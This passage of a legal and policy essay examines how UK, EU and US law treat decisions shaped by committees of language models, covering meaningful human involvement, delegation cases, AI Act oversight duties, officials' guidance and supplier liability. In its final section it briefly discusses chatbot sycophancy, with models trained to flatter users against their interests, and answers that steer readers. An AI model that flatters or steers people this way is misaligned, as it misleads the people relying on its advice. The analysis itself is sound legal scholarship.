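Britain changed its version of the law on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, applies the same wording to the police but counts only adverse decisions as significant.

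The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains "meaningful human involvement" in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must look at the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every case, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision or simply applies the system's output. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

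For US federal agencies, OMB classes AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. Kupor (2026), director of the government's personnel office, applies this test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and looks for what actually justified the decision. The model's output is the justification for rejecting an applicant if the official's recorded reason merely restates it, but not if the official worked through the application and would have reached the same result without the model's summary.

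The table applies the three tests to the taxi refusal, supposing for the last one that a federal agency ran the scheme.

| | EU | United Kingdom | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Does the decision-maker draw strongly on the output? | Was a person meaningfully involved? | Was the output a principal basis for the decision? |
| Most useful evidence | How often a recommended refusal becomes a refusal | What the officer read and could change | Whose reasoning is in the file |
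| Taxi refusal | Automated, if officers nearly always agree | Automated, because she never opened the letter | High-impact, because she added no reasons |
| Consequence | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Lawful with safeguards, but stricter for health data | Lawful with tests, monitoring and a route of appeal, unless waived |

The tests can give different results. An officer who reads every letter and still accepts 98% of the recommendations is meaningfully involved in the British sense, and her own review supplies the reasons required by the American test. A court that considered only the outcomes might still find that the town draws strongly on the committee. An officer who overturns a fifth of the recommendations at random would look independent by that measure but fail the other two.

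Because the committee used health data from the patient's medical letter, even the more permissive British law requires her explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis backed by a substantial public interest. A town that sends the letter to five companies' models for convenience may have neither.

Of the three tests, only the American one could plausibly cover a decision like closing the bus route, because it includes effects on health and safety that don't depend on an assessment of one person. It is weaker in other ways. Agencies judge for themselves whether an output was a principal basis for a decision, and their chief AI officers can waive the safeguards. Agencies must publish summaries of these determinations and waivers, but Kupor's memorandum gives a rejected applicant no right to sue. The memorandum opens by warning agencies that they may be losing efficiency and quality by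 not adopting AI.

### Who may hand over a decision

Since long before computers, the law has limited when public officials can pass their powers to someone else. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a British company challenged a wartime order taking over its factory, because an official had signed it and no minister had considered it. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, reasoning that ministers can't personally make the thousands of decisions the law assigns to them, so a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave important work to someone too junior to do it would have to answer for that in Parliament.

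The same could be said of a minister who chose a cheap model for an important decision. But Carltona rests on officials working under the minister, and it is doubtful that it covers software. Parliament has sometimes removed the doubt by legislating. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament would have had little need for this provision if ministers could already delegate to any machine.

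The Carltona principle doesn't apply to the town, which has no minister. Under the Local Government Act 1972, councils in England and Wales may delegate decisions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority. A committee under the Act consists of people, so a council may consult models about the bus route, but an officer or the councillors must still decide.

They must also decide in substance. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit under a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. This principle isn't limited to decisions about individuals, so it could apply to a council that resolved to follow its models' advice on every bus route. If the council did so out of habit,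 the breach would be harder to prove because there would be no written policy for a court to read.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court considered whether a letter produced by software contained a decision by the tax office. A tax officer had entered details into a template, and the resulting letter said that the taxpayer could clear his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that a decision needs a mental process as well as an outward sign of it. Nobody had thought about cancelling the interest, so the letter contained no decision to cancel it, and the taxpayer lost.

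Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the meaning of "decision" must adapt to automation. His view protects people better, because they can't tell whether anyone considered the letter they receive. Under the majority's view, an agency could disown a generous letter from a committee of models. By the same logic, a refusal that nobody considered might not be valid either, so the taxi applicant could argue that the town still hasn't decided her case.

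Under American law, a federal agency must explain a new rule and respond to significant public comments, and courts generally judge the rule by the explanation the agency gave at the time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* warns that a court may strike down a rule because the agency failed to answer a comment. A model's summary that omits an important objection can therefore put the whole rule at risk. The essay leaves open whether administrative law allows agencies to use models in this way.

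Judges rarely ask officials what went on in their minds, so well-written reasons from a model might satisfy a court even if no official worked through them. But in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had decided first and found the reason later. If officials chose to repeal a rule and then asked a committee of models to justify it, the saved prompt could be similar evidence.

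### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone uses it to make a decision. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit checks, law enforcement and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The taxi scheme could well be one of these, but general advice on whether to run a bus is not on the list.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

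A supplier might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a training video or an on-screen warning, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. An officer with one minute per case may rely on the machine too much even when she knows she is doing it. The duty to provide "support" could help her more, if regulators interpret it to include enough time. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

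None of these duties applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the first date was 2 August 2026 until an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

A system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence a decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the conditions, one of which is that the system only performs a preparatory task. A town could try to describe its taxi committee this way, with one model extracting facts, another checking the rules and a third writing a summary. However, the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and judging a patient's health and circumstances from her file very likely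 counts as profiling.

The European Commission has also tried to close this loophole in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, components that together materially influence a decision should count as one system. Another firm, Freshfields, explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Both points would matter for committees, whose suppliers could otherwise present each model as a minor assistant.

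The draft also affects who is responsible when a town uses a general chatbot. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads it as placing the duties mainly on whoever directs the model to a high-risk purpose. But a supplier that markets its model for almost everything may share those duties, unless it has clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its documents. A town that assembles five models with its own chair could therefore be responsible for a system that no supplier has tested as a whole.

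### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (2022) thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he compared what 41 policies expect of overseers with research on what people can do. He concludes that people mostly can't perform the task, and that requiring them to do it makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

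Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to supply evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency went ahead. The town could produce some of the evidence about oversight by planting twenty wrong recommendations among the taxi cases in a trial. If its officers caught only four, the council could no longer present the officers as a safeguard.

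One reply is that an official does more than catch errors. The patient can tell an official about her daughter's job, and the official can be moved by it or at least has to answer her. Another reply is that weak oversight may still be better than keeping the system out, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles did better with an imperfect chatbot than without one. Green could accept this result and still object to the reasoning behind many policies, because the chatbot's accuracy justified its use in Los Angeles, whereas the policies rely on an overseer whom nobody has tested.

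The legal scholar Johann Laux shares the worry but wants to improve oversight by treating overseers like other fallible office-holders. Democracies already limit officials' terms, make them give reasons and let others review their work. Such arrangements cost money, and they could become a formality as easily as a single officer's signature can. The disagreement is mainly about whether agencies would drop a bad system if they couldn't point to a human overseer, or would run it with less supervision.

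### Two sets of guidance for officials

Policy advice mostly falls outside these laws, so officials depend on voluntary guidance. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, which Helming and Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026, sets out a procedure.

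| | CRAFT | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to work without them | Decide whether the chatbot could influence the outcome, then name an owner and a checker |
| During use | Check the output against original sources and look for groups the model neglects | Vary the prompts, and use experts and ordinary searches to find other views |
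| Who answers | A named person for each decision | The owner explains, and the checker approves or sends the work back |
| What to record | Where and how the model was used, in more detail if it shaped the substance | What the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which other framings they explored |

Helming and Marsh worry most about answers that are accurate but steer the reader. In their example, a chatbot recommends charging drivers when asked for the best way to reduce traffic, but recommends public transport when asked how to do so while protecting commuters on low incomes. Their fictional official therefore lists the people affected before opening the chatbot, and marks everything added afterwards. If the town's officer had written "hospital patients" on such a list, the chair model's omission would have been easy to spot.

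CRAFT covers some things this procedure leaves out, such as whether the town could still do the work if a supplier withdrew its model. It also calls for disclosure to the people affected by a policy, whereas AlgorithmWatch's record is mainly for colleagues. But Fourie and colleagues don't explain how the named person should find time to check. Naming her without giving her time, information or authority would create the crumple zone Elish describes. Helming and Marsh want managers to plan time for the checks, even under pressure, and to return work that arrives without a record of prompts, checks and changes.

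Neither group reports a trial of whether its advice improves decisions. At the £40 an hour assumed earlier, if the record takes an hour and the check half an hour, they add £60 to the cost of a recommendation. That is a small expense when the decision is about a bus route, but a large one when it is about a park bench, so it helps that AlgorithmWatch exempts tasks that can't influence the outcome, such as copying data into a table.

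### Rules that committees still need

Both documents are written for officials who use chatbots one at a time or side by side, and following either document exactly would leave several problems with committees unsolved.

Neither requires an official to publish the members' disagreement. A simple rule, similar to Pamuk's published dissents, would be to attach the first vote and the minority's strongest reason to every recommendation. It should be the first vote because members tend to converge once they read each other's answers.

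Neither calls for proof that the members are independent. Helming and Marsh come close when they warn that similar answers from different users show "shared influence" rather than consensus. The same warning applies within a committee. Five members with the error correlation that Kohli measured, 0.44, are worth 5/2.76, or about 1.8 independent votes. A supplier that advertises five advisers could publish this figure for the kinds of question its customers ask, along with the test used to obtain it.

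The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and requires agencies to give staff a way to report outputs that break them. But every model on a committee could meet these terms and all of them could still make the same mistake.

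The chair model needs separate rules. The town should decide whether the chair may also be a member, whether it may recommend something that no member proposed, and which objections it must always report. AlgorithmWatch's checker should receive the members' answers as well as the final text, because otherwise nobody can see what the chair left out. The file should also name the exact version of each model.

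A further rule would cover the person who checks the officer's work. Under either document, the manager could ask the same committee whether the work was sound and record this as a check. That would satisfy the procedure but add almost nothing, for the same reason that three levels of approval fail when they all rely on one model.

### What suppliers owe the people they advise

Someone who asks a committee of language models about their own pension has no manager or council to hold responsible for the decision. Human advisers often owe their clients a duty of care, which requires reasonable skill, and some also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires putting the client's interests first. Investment advisers in the United States owe both. The supplier of a general chatbot has no settled equivalent duty to its users.

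English law might impose a duty of care in some cases. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that people who give careless advice can be liable if they take responsibility for it and someone reasonably relies on it. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Chatbots carry similar warnings, although later laws limit how far a business can rely on these warnings against consumers.

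A company that puts a chatbot on its own website can less easily deny responsibility for what it says. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. But the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which a company can be expected to know. Carelessness would be much harder to prove if a chatbot had advised a customer on whether to move to another city for work.

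Claimants can also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead against Character.AI, a company that makes chatbot characters, in a case over a boy's death. She distinguished faults in the app's design from the ideas it expressed. Sycophancy might count as a design fault, since it comes from how developers train a model and affects answers on every subject. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, including psychological harm, and for damaged property, but not for purely financial losses such as those from a bad pension choice.

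A duty of loyalty would deal with sycophancy more directly. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed one for companies that hold people's personal data, by analogy with doctors and lawyers. Under such a duty, a supplier that knew users preferred flattering answers couldn't train its model to flatter them against their interests. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) object that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, so the two duties would conflict whenever flattery was profitable.

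Several American states have sued OpenAI. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public about a product. A state can win such a case without showing that the supplier of a chatbot owes each user careful advice, and the supplier might respond by making more modest promises without changing its model. Private suits are more likely to test what a supplier owes to an individual. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, brought one against OpenAI in August 2025.

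A committee makes it harder for an individual to sue. If an app sends a question about a pension to four companies' models and has a chair model write the answer, the app's maker is the obvious defendant, because it chose the members and delivered the advice. But it may be a small firm that cannot pay compensation. If users paste the question into four chat windows themselves, each supplier can point out that the users saw three other answers and chose which one to follow.
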